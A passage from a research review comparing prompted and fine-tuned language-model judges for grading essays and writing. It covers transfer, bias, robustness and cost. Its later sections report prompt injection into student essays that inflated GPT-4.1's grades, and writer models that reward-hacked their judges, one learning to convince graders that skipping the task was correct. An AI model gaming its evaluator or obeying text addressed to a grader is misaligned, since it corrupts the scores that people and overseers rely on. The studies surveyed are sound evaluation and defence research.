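A trained judge may be unable to work with a new scale at all. Hou and colleagues listed their ASAP-trained BERT as "not applicable" to ELLIPSE. Judges that write their verdicts don't have this limitation in principle, because a user can put any rubric or question in the prompt. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such judges can in fact apply the rubrics and questions they are given.

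The table shows how four open judges from 2023 performed on one another's tests, which consist of chatbot answers. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time, JudgeLM and PandaLM to judge pairs, and Auto-J to do both. Results are correlations with the reference scores for Prometheus's test and the share of correct choices for the other two tests in the table.

| Judge | Prometheus's test (scores) | PandaLM's test (pairs) | JudgeLM's test (pairs) |
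|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.864 | 29.0% | 24.6% |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer separately | | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.398 | 68.2% | 82.4% |
| PandaLM 7B | 0.417 | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.614 | 72.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), prompted | 0.636 | 64.4% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), prompted | 0.742 | 75.8% | 84.2% |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test but chose correctly in only 29% of PandaLM's pairs. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since a tie counts as a third possible answer. Letting Prometheus score each answer separately and comparing the scores raised its accuracy to 45%, still far below GPT-4's 76%. Some of the remaining errors are probably false ties, because two answers will often get the same score on a five-point scale. Switching from comparing answers to scoring them was also hard for JudgeLM and PandaLM, whose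 scores correlated with the reference scores at only about 0.4.

The judges coped better when the form of the verdict stayed the same. JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM on PandaLM's test, and Auto-J did better than either. PandaLM trailed JudgeLM by 16 points on JudgeLM's test, but GPT-4 had labelled both that test and JudgeLM's training data, while PandaLM had learned from GPT-3.5's labels. Part of that gap may therefore exist because JudgeLM had learned to imitate the model that labelled the test.

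Huang and colleagues also changed the criterion in the prompt. They asked Prometheus and Auto-J to look for factual errors or toxic language, then repeated the test with the judges' original, general instructions. The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus identified factual errors in answers to questions with 47.9% accuracy when the prompt named the criterion and 48.9% when it did not. GPT-4 reached 72.5%. Auto-J's results on these tests also barely changed between the two prompts.

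Huang and colleagues don't discuss one exception. When Auto-J had to choose the safer of two answers, naming the criterion raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it was still responding to instructions at least partly. None of the criteria were qualities of writing such as organisation or style, but a teacher who wants separate scores for those qualities should still check that a trained judge's scores change when the rubric does.

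### Do trained judges become narrow classifiers?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a general model into a "task-specific classifier", one that learns which labels go with which texts in one dataset and loses much of its ability to follow new instructions. As evidence, they trained three models on the same labels. The first was Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, which wrote its verdicts as text. The second was Vicuna with a new output layer that gave only a label or a number. The third was DeBERTa, an encoder model about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

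On Prometheus's data, the three models' scores had correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the reference scores and 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's scores.

Models that learn the same labels well are bound to agree to some extent, so the question is whether they agree more than that alone would explain. If two judges correlate with the reference scores at $r_1$ and $r_2$ and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other should be about

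$$r_{12} = r_1 \times r_2$$

For the two versions of Vicuna, this gives 0.826 × 0.846, or 0.70. The actual figure is 0.96, so the two models must make many of the same mistakes. For GPT-4 and the Vicuna that writes its verdicts, the formula gives 0.742 × 0.826, or 0.61, and the actual figure is 0.63, so GPT-4 shares hardly any of the trained models' mistakes. The training data determined both how accurate these judges were and which texts they got wrong, whatever kind of model the researchers started from.

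This supports the claim about judges trained on one dataset with one fixed prompt, but doesn't show that all fine-tuning has this effect. Later developers have used more varied training material. Prometheus 2 was trained both to score and to compare, and R3 was trained on data from 45 datasets. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites several later judges as matching larger prompted models and being less prone to common biases.

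Wider training has let judges give verdicts in more forms, but it hasn't reliably made them better at applying unfamiliar criteria. Prometheus 2 was much worse than GPT-5 mini at rating the coherence of news summaries, and RubriX lost most of its lead over its prompted base model on ELLIPSE essays.

### Writers with different first languages

A judge can cope well with new topics and still treat groups of writers differently. TOEFL11 is useful for checking this because its essays are spread evenly over eleven first languages. Gayed compared only essays that human raters had put in the same band (low, medium or high), because the groups' overall results differ widely. For example, the raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers'.

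Within every band, the fine-tuned Gemma gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On the TOEFL's five-point scale, the gap was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones. The eleven languages ranked in nearly the same order in each band.

These gaps are small, but they can change results for writers near a boundary. Gemma rated 51% of the European speakers' low essays as medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian speakers'. It also rated 48% of the Japanese speakers' high essays as medium, compared with 14% of the German speakers'. Overall accuracy shows almost none of this difference, at 79.1% for Japanese speakers and 76.5% for German speakers.

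Gayed found no sign that the training data caused these differences between first-language groups. The 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet Gemma scored the Korean speakers below the average for their band and the Spanish speakers above it. Gemma also scored Chinese speakers below average, although they had written more of the training essays than any other group.

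The gap may still not be a bias, because an essay in the published medium band may have earned anything from 2.5 to 3.5. Suppose that 50% of the European speakers' medium essays had earned a 3.5, 30% a 3 and 20% a 2.5, and that the East Asian speakers' shares were 20%, 30% and 50%. The groups' true averages would be 3.15 and 2.85, so even a perfectly fair judge would score them 0.30 apart on average. Such a difference is plausible, because a group with more essays in the high band probably also has more near the top of the medium band.

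Gemma might equally be reacting to sentence patterns or ways of organising an essay that are common among speakers of certain languages but that the rubric doesn't penalise. Gayed points out that the original scores, or a second human rating of some of the essays, could show which explanation is right. He also cites Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who found that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gave German speakers in particular scores that were too high, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Gemma. But their essays came from the same collection and had the same coarse labels, which could still explain the pattern in both studies.

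Gayed didn't run a prompted model on these essays, so his results give no reason to think that a frontier model would be fairer.

### Texts by newer models

Another problem for judges of machine-written text is that the models that write it keep changing. Singh and colleagues tested how trained judges cope with this change, using answers to mathematics problems. They divided nine open models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges on pairs of answers from one group or the other. Each pair contained a right answer and a wrong answer from the same model.

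The table shows results on problems the judges had not seen, for one of the three training methods. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Trained on | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | nothing (prompted) | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | older answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
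| | newer answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Ministral 8B | nothing (prompted) | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | older answers | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| | newer answers | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | nothing (prompted) | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | older answers | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| | newer answers | 39.6% | 40.9% |

Singh and colleagues measure ageing partly by how much a judge's performance drops when it is trained on older answers and then judges newer ones. Mistral drops by 3.2 points after this training, but it drops by 2.7 points even without it, so most of the decline could simply be because the newer models' mistakes are harder to spot.

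Holding the test fixed and changing the training data is more informative. On newer answers, a Mistral judge trained on newer answers does 4.4 points better than one trained on older answers. Across all the judges and training methods, this advantage ranges from 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics and from 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. (The 7.6 is Mistral's in the text of the paper, but Ministral's, under a different training method, in the detailed results.) A judge trained on older answers therefore loses some accuracy on newer ones but remains much better than the same model without training.

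Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers, instead of starting again, gave uneven gains in Singh and colleagues' detailed results. On newer answers, the extra training added 0.7 points for Mistral and nothing for Ministral, while for Llama it recovered about half the advantage of starting again. These results are less encouraging than the paper's claim that the extra training nearly removes that advantage for the two Mistral-made judges.

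Accuracy fell more on new questions than on answers from newer models. The Mistral judge trained on newer answers was right on 79.1% of pairs when its training data included the question with different answers, and on 69.7% when the question was new. The untrained Mistral did equally well on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. The trained judge had apparently learned something about the particular training questions, just as an essay judge can learn what good answers to one exam task look like.

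These figures may not apply to prose, because a mathematics answer is right or wrong however it is written. A judge such as WQRM could become outdated faster, because it learned from editors' corrections to older models' drafts. If newer models make fewer of those mistakes, it will have fewer cues for judging their writing.

Prompted judges can also change over time, and their users may not notice. Gayed cites Pack, Barrett and Escalante (2024), who had four commercial models score essays by English learners at two times and found that the correlation with human scores had fallen. A company can update a model it hosts, but a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. A school that needs grades to be comparable from year to year has good reason to prefer the downloaded model, even if it is slightly less accurate.

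### How much the prompt changes the verdict

Changing a prompted judge's instructions can also introduce error. Hardy cites research in which small changes to a prompt shifted a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case from outside essay scoring, but the prompting method makes a large difference there too. On TOEFL11, GPT-4o's QWK was 0.238 when it scored essays directly, 0.532 when it scored several qualities separately and combined the results, and 0.645 when it compared pairs of essays.

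The scoring method can matter more than the model. Shibata and Miyamura tried five models on ASAP, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o. The models' average QWK values ranged from 0.194 to 0.509 with direct scoring and from 0.617 to 0.670 with pairwise comparison.

Adding graded examples to a judge's prompt can lower its accuracy. When Huang and colleagues added two to four examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test rose from 64.4% to 70.7%, but GPT-4's fell from 75.8% to 64.9%. The GPT-4 result doesn't match their statement that the examples improved the commercial models by a large margin. Of the three trained judges that took the same test, only JudgeLM lost more accuracy than GPT-4, falling from 68.2% to 41.1%. Auto-J's accuracy fell by about four points, and PandaLM's didn't change. PandaLM's training labels came from GPT-3.5, so if the examples came from that training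 data, they may have taught GPT-4 a weaker judge's standards. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning first raised its accuracy slightly, from 75.8% to 77.1%.

A prompt can also contain information that should not affect the score. In May 2024, Hardy twice gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's story about astronauts and asked for a score from 0 to 2 for spelling, punctuation and grammar. The prompts differed only in one word, which described the pupil as "White" or "Black". ChatGPT gave the "White" pupil a 1 and the "Black" pupil a 0. Its written feedback also differed, mentioning "several" errors in one case and "numerous" errors in the other.

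This result is alarming, but it comes from one story scored once under each label. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. If it gave this story a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time, whatever the label, a single pair of runs would favour the "White" pupil one time in four. Separating bias from chance would require scoring many essays many times under each label. Hardy offers the example only to show how easily a prompt can bring out a bias. He also notes that a teacher may ask for just one answer, and an undeserved 0 hurts the pupil just as much if chance caused it.

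Hardy's larger experiment gives stronger evidence that racial labels affect what models write about pupils, although it didn't involve scoring. He used an assistant from Khan Academy to generate 69 learning plans for a hypothetical child. The plans recommended small-group or individual mathematics teaching in 81% of cases when the child was described as White and 28% when the child was described as Black, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving race out of the prompt is an easy precaution, but the writing itself can still reveal things about the writer, and Gemma received no label for first language either.

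## Which kind of judge is easier to mislead?

Polished wording misled trained judges from 2023 far more often than it misled GPT-4. Text addressed to the grader can mislead any judge that follows written instructions, including every prompted judge. Both kinds of judge can end up rewarding bad writing when developers train a writing model to raise the judge's score.

### Polished answers that miss the point

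LLMBar tests whether good presentation misleads a judge. It has one set of ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and four sets of adversarial pairs. In an adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction, while the other doesn't but looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair of this kind from another test. The instruction asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The right answer is "Dolphin and shark," and the wrong one is a complete sentence that names three animals.

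Huang and colleagues used LLMBar to test GPT-4, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and the four open judges from their transfer tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the right answer.

| Set of pairs | JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM 7B | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 7B | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-4 (November 2023), prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 93.5 |
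| Adversarial: Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial: GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 42.4 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial: GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial: Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 75.0 |

The four open judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing on every adversarial set. Prometheus scored between 17% and 33%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. The open judges were also weak on ordinary pairs, so their low scores probably came partly from failing to recognize whether an answer followed the instruction. But that failure alone would produce scores of about 50%, so scores near 20% mean that the judges favored the more polished answers. Prometheus may be a partial exception, because it was trained to score single answers and some of its errors could be ties.

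Huang and colleagues suggest that language models prefer fluent, wordy text because they learned to produce it. Their evidence is that DeBERTa, an encoder that doesn't generate text, did better than the four open judges on all the adversarial sets. GPT-4 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also learned to write fluently and did best of all. A capable model can evidently overcome this preference, at least when it has an explicit instruction to check the answer against.

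LLMBar's wrong answers fail to follow an instruction, so the closest equivalent in an exam is a fluent essay on the wrong subject, or one that ignores the text it was supposed to discuss. LLMBar doesn't test whether a judge notices weak evidence in an essay that stays on the subject. Essay rubrics also usually give marks for vocabulary and style, so rewarding polish is partly correct when judging essays. But a judge's tendency to overrate polish probably arises in the same way with essays as with chatbot answers. If fluent texts nearly always have the better labels in the training data, a judge can reach high agreement without learning to tell fluency from content.

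### Padded, repeated and misspelt responses

Essay scoring had this problem long before language models. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, complained that most papers on new scorers reported only agreement with human raters, measured by QWK, although essay quality depends on many things, including coherence, relevance and grammar. They proposed testing scorers on deliberately altered essays. A scorer with a high QWK on unaltered essays may still give high scores to padded ones.

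Walsh and Ivan (2026) report in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that early automated scorers raised an essay's score when somebody repeated whole paragraphs or inserted stock phrases such as "on the other hand". They also describe a later study in which Ravindran and Choi found the same weakness in a scorer built on a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies BERT and GPT. Pasting in a second copy of the response raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

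Walsh and Ivan, who work for the testing company Acuity Insights, ran similar tests on a newer system. In this system, GPT-5-series models check a response for specified features, and a small regression model, fitted to human ratings, converts those features into a score from 1 to 5. The system combines a prompted judge with a trained one. In the responses, which average 54 words, students describe how they would handle a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 responses and had the system rescore them.

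| Change to the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Second copy of the response added | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested added | 3.09 |
| Restatement of the situation added | 3.12 |
| Memorised sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters altered at random | 2.24 |

Padding didn't help, even when it made the response 77% longer, and repetition lowered the score. The system also heavily penalised responses that Walsh and Ivan matched with the wrong question. The memorised sentence raised the average by 0.17 points, and no other addition raised it by more than 0.01. The gain is small, but Walsh and Ivan didn't test several memorised sentences together, as a coached student might use them.

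The results are encouraging for judges that look for specific content, but they don't show that prompting was the reason. Walsh and Ivan designed their system to ignore the quality of the writing, whereas an essay scorer has to reward it. Their system could still read responses with nearly a third of their characters altered, which is useful in a test of teamwork but would be a fault in a writing exam unless the judge scored spelling separately. None of these studies tested a prompted frontier model and a fine-tuned essay scorer on the same padded essays. Walsh and Ivan also didn't test responses with their sentences in the wrong order, which would show how much a judge relies on structure.

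### Small changes in wording

A judge can also go wrong when nobody is trying to fool it. Wu and colleagues altered the requests and chatbot answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes were trivial, such as extra spaces around punctuation, and others imitated ordinary variation, such as typos and paraphrases. They made these changes to both answers in a pair, so any loss of style should have affected both equally. A few others were meant to confuse the judge, such as code comments that labelled the right answer bad and the wrong one good.

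All seven scalar and three generative reward models that Wu and colleagues tested became less accurate, in some cases falling below chance. The scalar model with the best original score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, right and wrong answers give their results in different formats. When the researchers swapped the formats, accuracy in one case fell from above 95% to 73%, so the model was relying partly on the format.

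They also tried a remedy. They paraphrased each training answer $y$ to get a second version, $\tilde{y}$, and penalised the model for scoring the two differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(R(y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(R(y) - R(\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

Here $R$ is the model's score, $s$ is the human score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On conversation, a model trained the standard way fell from 93.6% on the original pairs to 78.3% on the altered ones. The model with the penalty fell from 90.5% to 82.6%, so it did about three points worse than the standard model on the original pairs but about four points better on the altered ones. Most of the alterations were not paraphrases, so the training had made the model steadier under other kinds of change too.

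These tests didn't include prompted frontier models, but rewording can affect prompted judges too. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 grade short science answers and then altered the answers. Paraphrasing had almost no effect, while replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy more than any other change. But some replacements altered the meaning or broke the grammar, so the judge was sometimes right to change the grade.

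### Text addressed to the grader

A prompted judge receives the teacher's instructions and the student's essay as one text. Its developers trained it to follow instructions in such text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will follow only the teacher's. A student can therefore include instructions to the judge in the essay, which security researchers call prompt injection.

An encoder with a numeric output can't obey a sentence addressed to the grader, because it has learned only to convert text into a score. The sentence may still raise or lower the score a little, as any sentence might. A judge's vulnerability therefore depends on whether it follows instructions, not on whether it has had further training. Prometheus starts from a chat model and receives its rubric in the prompt, so it may be vulnerable too. However, Huang and colleagues found that it barely responded when they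 changed its instructions, so it may also ignore instructions in the text it grades.

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, measured how large the effect can be. They randomly selected 100 essays by ninth-graders from a national trial exam in Estonia, which graders mark on nine criteria worth up to 3 points each. They had GPT-4.1 mark each essay with and without an added sentence addressed to the grader. Their grading prompt contained no protection against such text.

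The added sentence raised every essay's score, by 2 to 16 points out of 27 and by 6.43 on average. Without it, GPT-4.1 gave the ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points on average, which left room for an average gain of only about 9. The actual average gain was roughly 70% of that, though Karjus and colleagues call most of the gains small.

Karjus and colleagues also built trained scorers for five of the nine criteria, such as punctuation and vocabulary. These scorers use regression on features like the number of missing commas, and their marks were about as close to the human marks as the language models' were, or closer. The trained scorers couldn't have obeyed the added sentence, but the researchers didn't run them on the altered essays, so we don't know how much their marks would have changed.

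Deng and colleagues got a much more reassuring result from Qwen2.5, which rejected over 90% of the texts they substituted for students' science answers. Some of these texts were empty replies, such as "I don't know", and others tried to persuade the judge or imitated the format of a grade.

The studies' results probably differ more because of their design than because of the models. Deng and colleagues removed the student's answer entirely, which left nothing that deserved credit. Their prompt also gave the judge a reference answer, which the replacement didn't match. The Estonian study kept the essays, most of which deserved a fair number of marks. The added sentence only had to turn a 2 into a 3 on a criterion such as clarity of argument, which has no reference answer. GPT-4.1 marked each criterion separately, so the sentence had nine chances to raise the mark.

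The two studies also count success differently. Deng and colleagues counted how often the judge refused credit, while Karjus and colleagues counted every extra point. A student is much more likely to add misleading text to a real answer than to submit that text alone, so the Estonian test is closer to what a school should worry about. Deng and colleagues didn't test additions to partly correct answers. Even when they replaced the answer, the judge sometimes gave partial credit because it treated a claim about the answer's quality as the student's own comment.

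Karjus and colleagues recommend telling the judge to treat everything in the essay as material to grade, and having people check the results. A human marker would probably notice a sentence unrelated to the essay.

### Writing models that learn to please a judge

A writing model trained on a judge's scores can gradually find whatever the judge overvalues, even if no human writer would have thought of it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality doesn't.

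In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained two copies of a raw 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write, mostly in Chinese. One copy learned from a scalar reward model and the other from a generative one that wrote a critique before comparing two texts. The first copy's responses degenerated into largely unreadable text, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, above both the second copy (8.29) and Qwen's own finished chat model (8.64). On Alibaba's own test, which Jia and colleagues say agrees well with human ratings, the first copy scored 2.83 and the second 3.84.

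The first copy had also learned to praise its own responses. In one test, its responses averaged 1,872 in length, of which 417 was explanation of how well the response met the request. The second copy's responses averaged 1,292, with 58 of explanation.

Before training began, the scalar judge picked the preferred text in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, and the generative judge in 57.5%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary texts is therefore a poor guide to how easily it will be misled once a writer starts optimising for its score. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the type of judge, because the two copies also learned by different algorithms. When Jia and colleagues started from a model that could already write well, the difference was small. People preferred the version trained with the generative judge in 28 of 166 comparisons and the other version in 18, and called the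 rest equal. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Training a writer model against a trained story judge can produce subtler faults than gibberish. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the habits that had to be penalised when a creative writer was trained against a preference model. Some stories ran past 2,000 words, repeated the same confrontation with new villains, and added epilogues after the natural ending. Others built a whole society around something like toothpaste to teach a single lesson about feelings. LitBench's training pairs were balanced for length to keep its judge from favouring longer stories, but a fault as specific as these invented societies would be hard to anticipate.

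*POLARIS* (2026), a project on writing long stories, gives one reason why trained judges may be easier to mislead. As the writer model changes, its texts become less like those the judge was trained on, so the judge's scores become less reliable just when the writer most depends on them. The project instead uses a prompted judge with a detailed rubric and adds human-written stories to the training. A prompted judge can't become outdated in this way, but it can still have fixed preferences that the writer could discover.

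Optimising lightly against a judge is less risky. When Chakrabarty and colleagues used WQRM only to choose the best of up to 20 revisions, professional writers agreed that its choices were better than random ones. The model that wrote the revisions was not trained on the scores, so it could not learn new ways to mislead WQRM.

### A better judge, and a writer that fooled it too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better judge prevents reward hacking. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored a large set of chatbot answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then trained writing models using each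 judge's scores as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

Most of the writers trained against score-only judges got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.88 to 0.90 (Krippendorff's alpha), but the writers still exploited the judge.

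The writers trained against reasoning judges seemed to do much better, because gpt-oss-120b also gave them high scores. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 texts by one of these writers, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and had learned to write text that convinced a judge that not doing them was correct. Nobody had taught it to address the grader. It learned to do so because training rewarded it.

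The same kind of text also fooled GPT-4.1, a prompted model that the writer model had never trained against. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chatbot test in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the writer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3. The trick was less effective in other cases. The writer scored only 39.1% on the test's harder general requests, and writers built from two other models didn't do as well. But when Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about this kind of text, it still failed to detect it. Protecting the prompt, as Karjus and colleagues advise, may therefore stop a sentence added by a student but not text from a model trained against a judge.

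The reasoning judges probably passed on gpt-oss-120b's blind spots. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the writers trained with those judges fooled only the judge used in their training. Writers trained with an untrained Qwen3 judge improved very little. This is the closest the experiments come to comparing prompted and trained judges for training writers, but the prompted judge was a small open model, not a frontier one.

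### Gaps in the rubric

Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward worse text if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained with rubrics to answer medical questions. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics. Frontier judges working without the rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%. No doctor determined which verdict was right, but the reversal shows that the result depended on the rubrics.

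*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding up points. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that a text meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each $s_i$ is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose an essay rubric gives 3 points for a well-supported argument and 1 each for an introduction, paragraphs, a conclusion and correct spelling. An essay with a well-supported argument and only one of the other four scores 4/7, the same as an essay with all four but no argument. Since the four are easier to learn, training pushes the writer towards the second kind of essay. One remedy is to group criteria and give a text credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

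A model may not need training to exploit a rubric. Karjus and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the Estonian exam's criteria as advice and had it write 20 essays, which GPT-4.1 then marked. Nineteen got the full 27 points and the other got 26. GPT-4.1 gave real twelfth-graders an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them about 14. No humans marked the generated essays, so they may have been very good, or GPT-4.1 may have favoured essays that fit its own interpretation of the rubric.

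### Checking one judge with another

Researchers usually look for reward hacking by adding a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from another family grade the writer's texts every 20 training steps, and measures the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. If that share grows, the writer is probably learning to exploit the training judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a prompted judge known biases to see when a writer began to exploit them.

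A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. WritingBench gave a high score to Jia and colleagues' unreadable model, and GPT-4.1 did the same for Liu and colleagues' writer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a more effective check for questions with a right answer. Making a judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 0.719 to 0.012. A judge could use this method to check an essay's factual claims, but not to judge a short story, which has no right answer.

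## When is it worth training a judge, and can the two kinds be combined?

Training an essay judge is worthwhile when people have scored a hundred or more essays on a task and many more on the same task still need grades. If the task changes often or human scores are scarce, a prompted judge is usually more practical, but somebody has to correct its scale using a sample of human scores. The two kinds can also be combined by sending some texts to a second judge, which helps only if that judge is better than the first on those texts.

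### How many scored essays a trained judge needs

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, measured how a judge's agreement with raters grows with the number of scored essays. Their judge, DualBERT, combines two small BERT encoders. They trained a separate copy for each ASAP task and tested it on other essays from that task. The table gives QWK averaged over the tasks and over the qualities that raters scored. The results in each row required two sets of scored essays, one to train the judge and one to choose its best version.

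| Scored essays per task (training + choosing) | DualBERT | DualBERT with additions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 + 16 | 0.494 | 0.627 |
| 32 + 32 | 0.599 | 0.675 |
| 128 + 128 | 0.675 | 0.718 |
| about 1,000 + 350 | 0.720 | 0.744 |

The additions include averaging several trained copies and stretching the scores to fit the human scale. In the first three rows, the judge also learns from its own grades on essays without human scores. Stretching the scores helped most in the 32 + 32 row, where it added 0.04, so a judge with few examples fits the human scale poorly too.

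For the overall score alone, plain DualBERT reached 0.636 with 32 + 32 essays, and 0.686 with some of the additions. About 64 scored essays may be enough to train a judge that outperforms a frontier model scoring directly (0.562 for GPT-5.5) and matches one that compares essays (0.653 for GPT-4o), although these studies used different samples. A trained judge has less of an advantage on essays by learners of English. In the 32-essay test on TOEFL11, plain DualBERT reached 0.514, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.574 by comparing essays, without training on them. The additions raised DualBERT to 0.586, and the full training set raised the plain version to 0.725.

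A school might do worse with so few essays. Choi and colleagues already had the essays' scores, so they could pick small samples with a balanced range. A school has to pick its essays before anyone scores them, and 32 random ones may include hardly any very weak or very strong work.

Training sets for literary prose have been larger, ranging from WQRM's 1,000 pairs of paragraphs to LitBench's 43,827 pairs of stories. The quality of the labels also matters. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends using scores from a well-documented rating process or, failing that, from subject experts.

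### Costs, feedback and control over the model

Prompted judges are now cheap enough that price rarely decides whether a school should prompt a judge or train one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made 110,571 calls to 12 models for about $460, or 0.4 cents a call. At that rate, grading 20,000 essays once would cost about $83. The judges returned only scores, so written comments would cost more. More elaborate prompting methods also take more time and computation. According to Choi and colleagues, comparing essays with Llama 3.1 8B takes about an hour per 100 essays, and a prompt with 20 graded examples is about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, compared with about 500 for DualBERT. Finding the best prompt takes further calls, though Manakina (2026), in *Learning to Grade Efficiently*, used 78.4% fewer by directing calls to the methods that were doing best instead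 of testing them all exhaustively.

The main expense of a small trained judge is the human scoring. Larger judges can need a lot of computing. Jin and colleagues needed about 160 hours on eight graphics processors to train their judge on one split of ASAP to write good feedback as well as give scores. Training it to give scores alone took half as long. Checking one piece of feedback with GPT-5.5 cost about $0.12.

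That expense is hard to justify if a school only wants comments. GPT-5.5 met 83% of the feedback criteria with instructions alone, compared with 84% for the trained judge, although GPT-5.5 also checked whether the criteria were met. A school could use a small trained judge for the grade and a frontier model for the comments, but the comments would not explain how the trained judge reached the grade and might contradict it.

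Privacy and reproducibility are reasons for a school to run its own model. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) points out that a school can fine-tune and use an open model without sending essays to an outside service. Kim and colleagues warn that pupils' short answers may contain identifying information when they are sent to a commercial model.

A hosted model can also change or disappear. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average severity differed within every pair. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so a school that had used it could not have rerun a grade for an appeal. These are reasons to download a model, but not necessarily to train one, because a school would get the same advantages from a downloaded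 model that it only prompts.

### Correcting a prompted judge with a few human scores

Sunkavalli tested how far a small sample of human scores can correct a prompted judge. The main test used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which evaluators at online correction services had scored from 0 to 1,000. The 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it.

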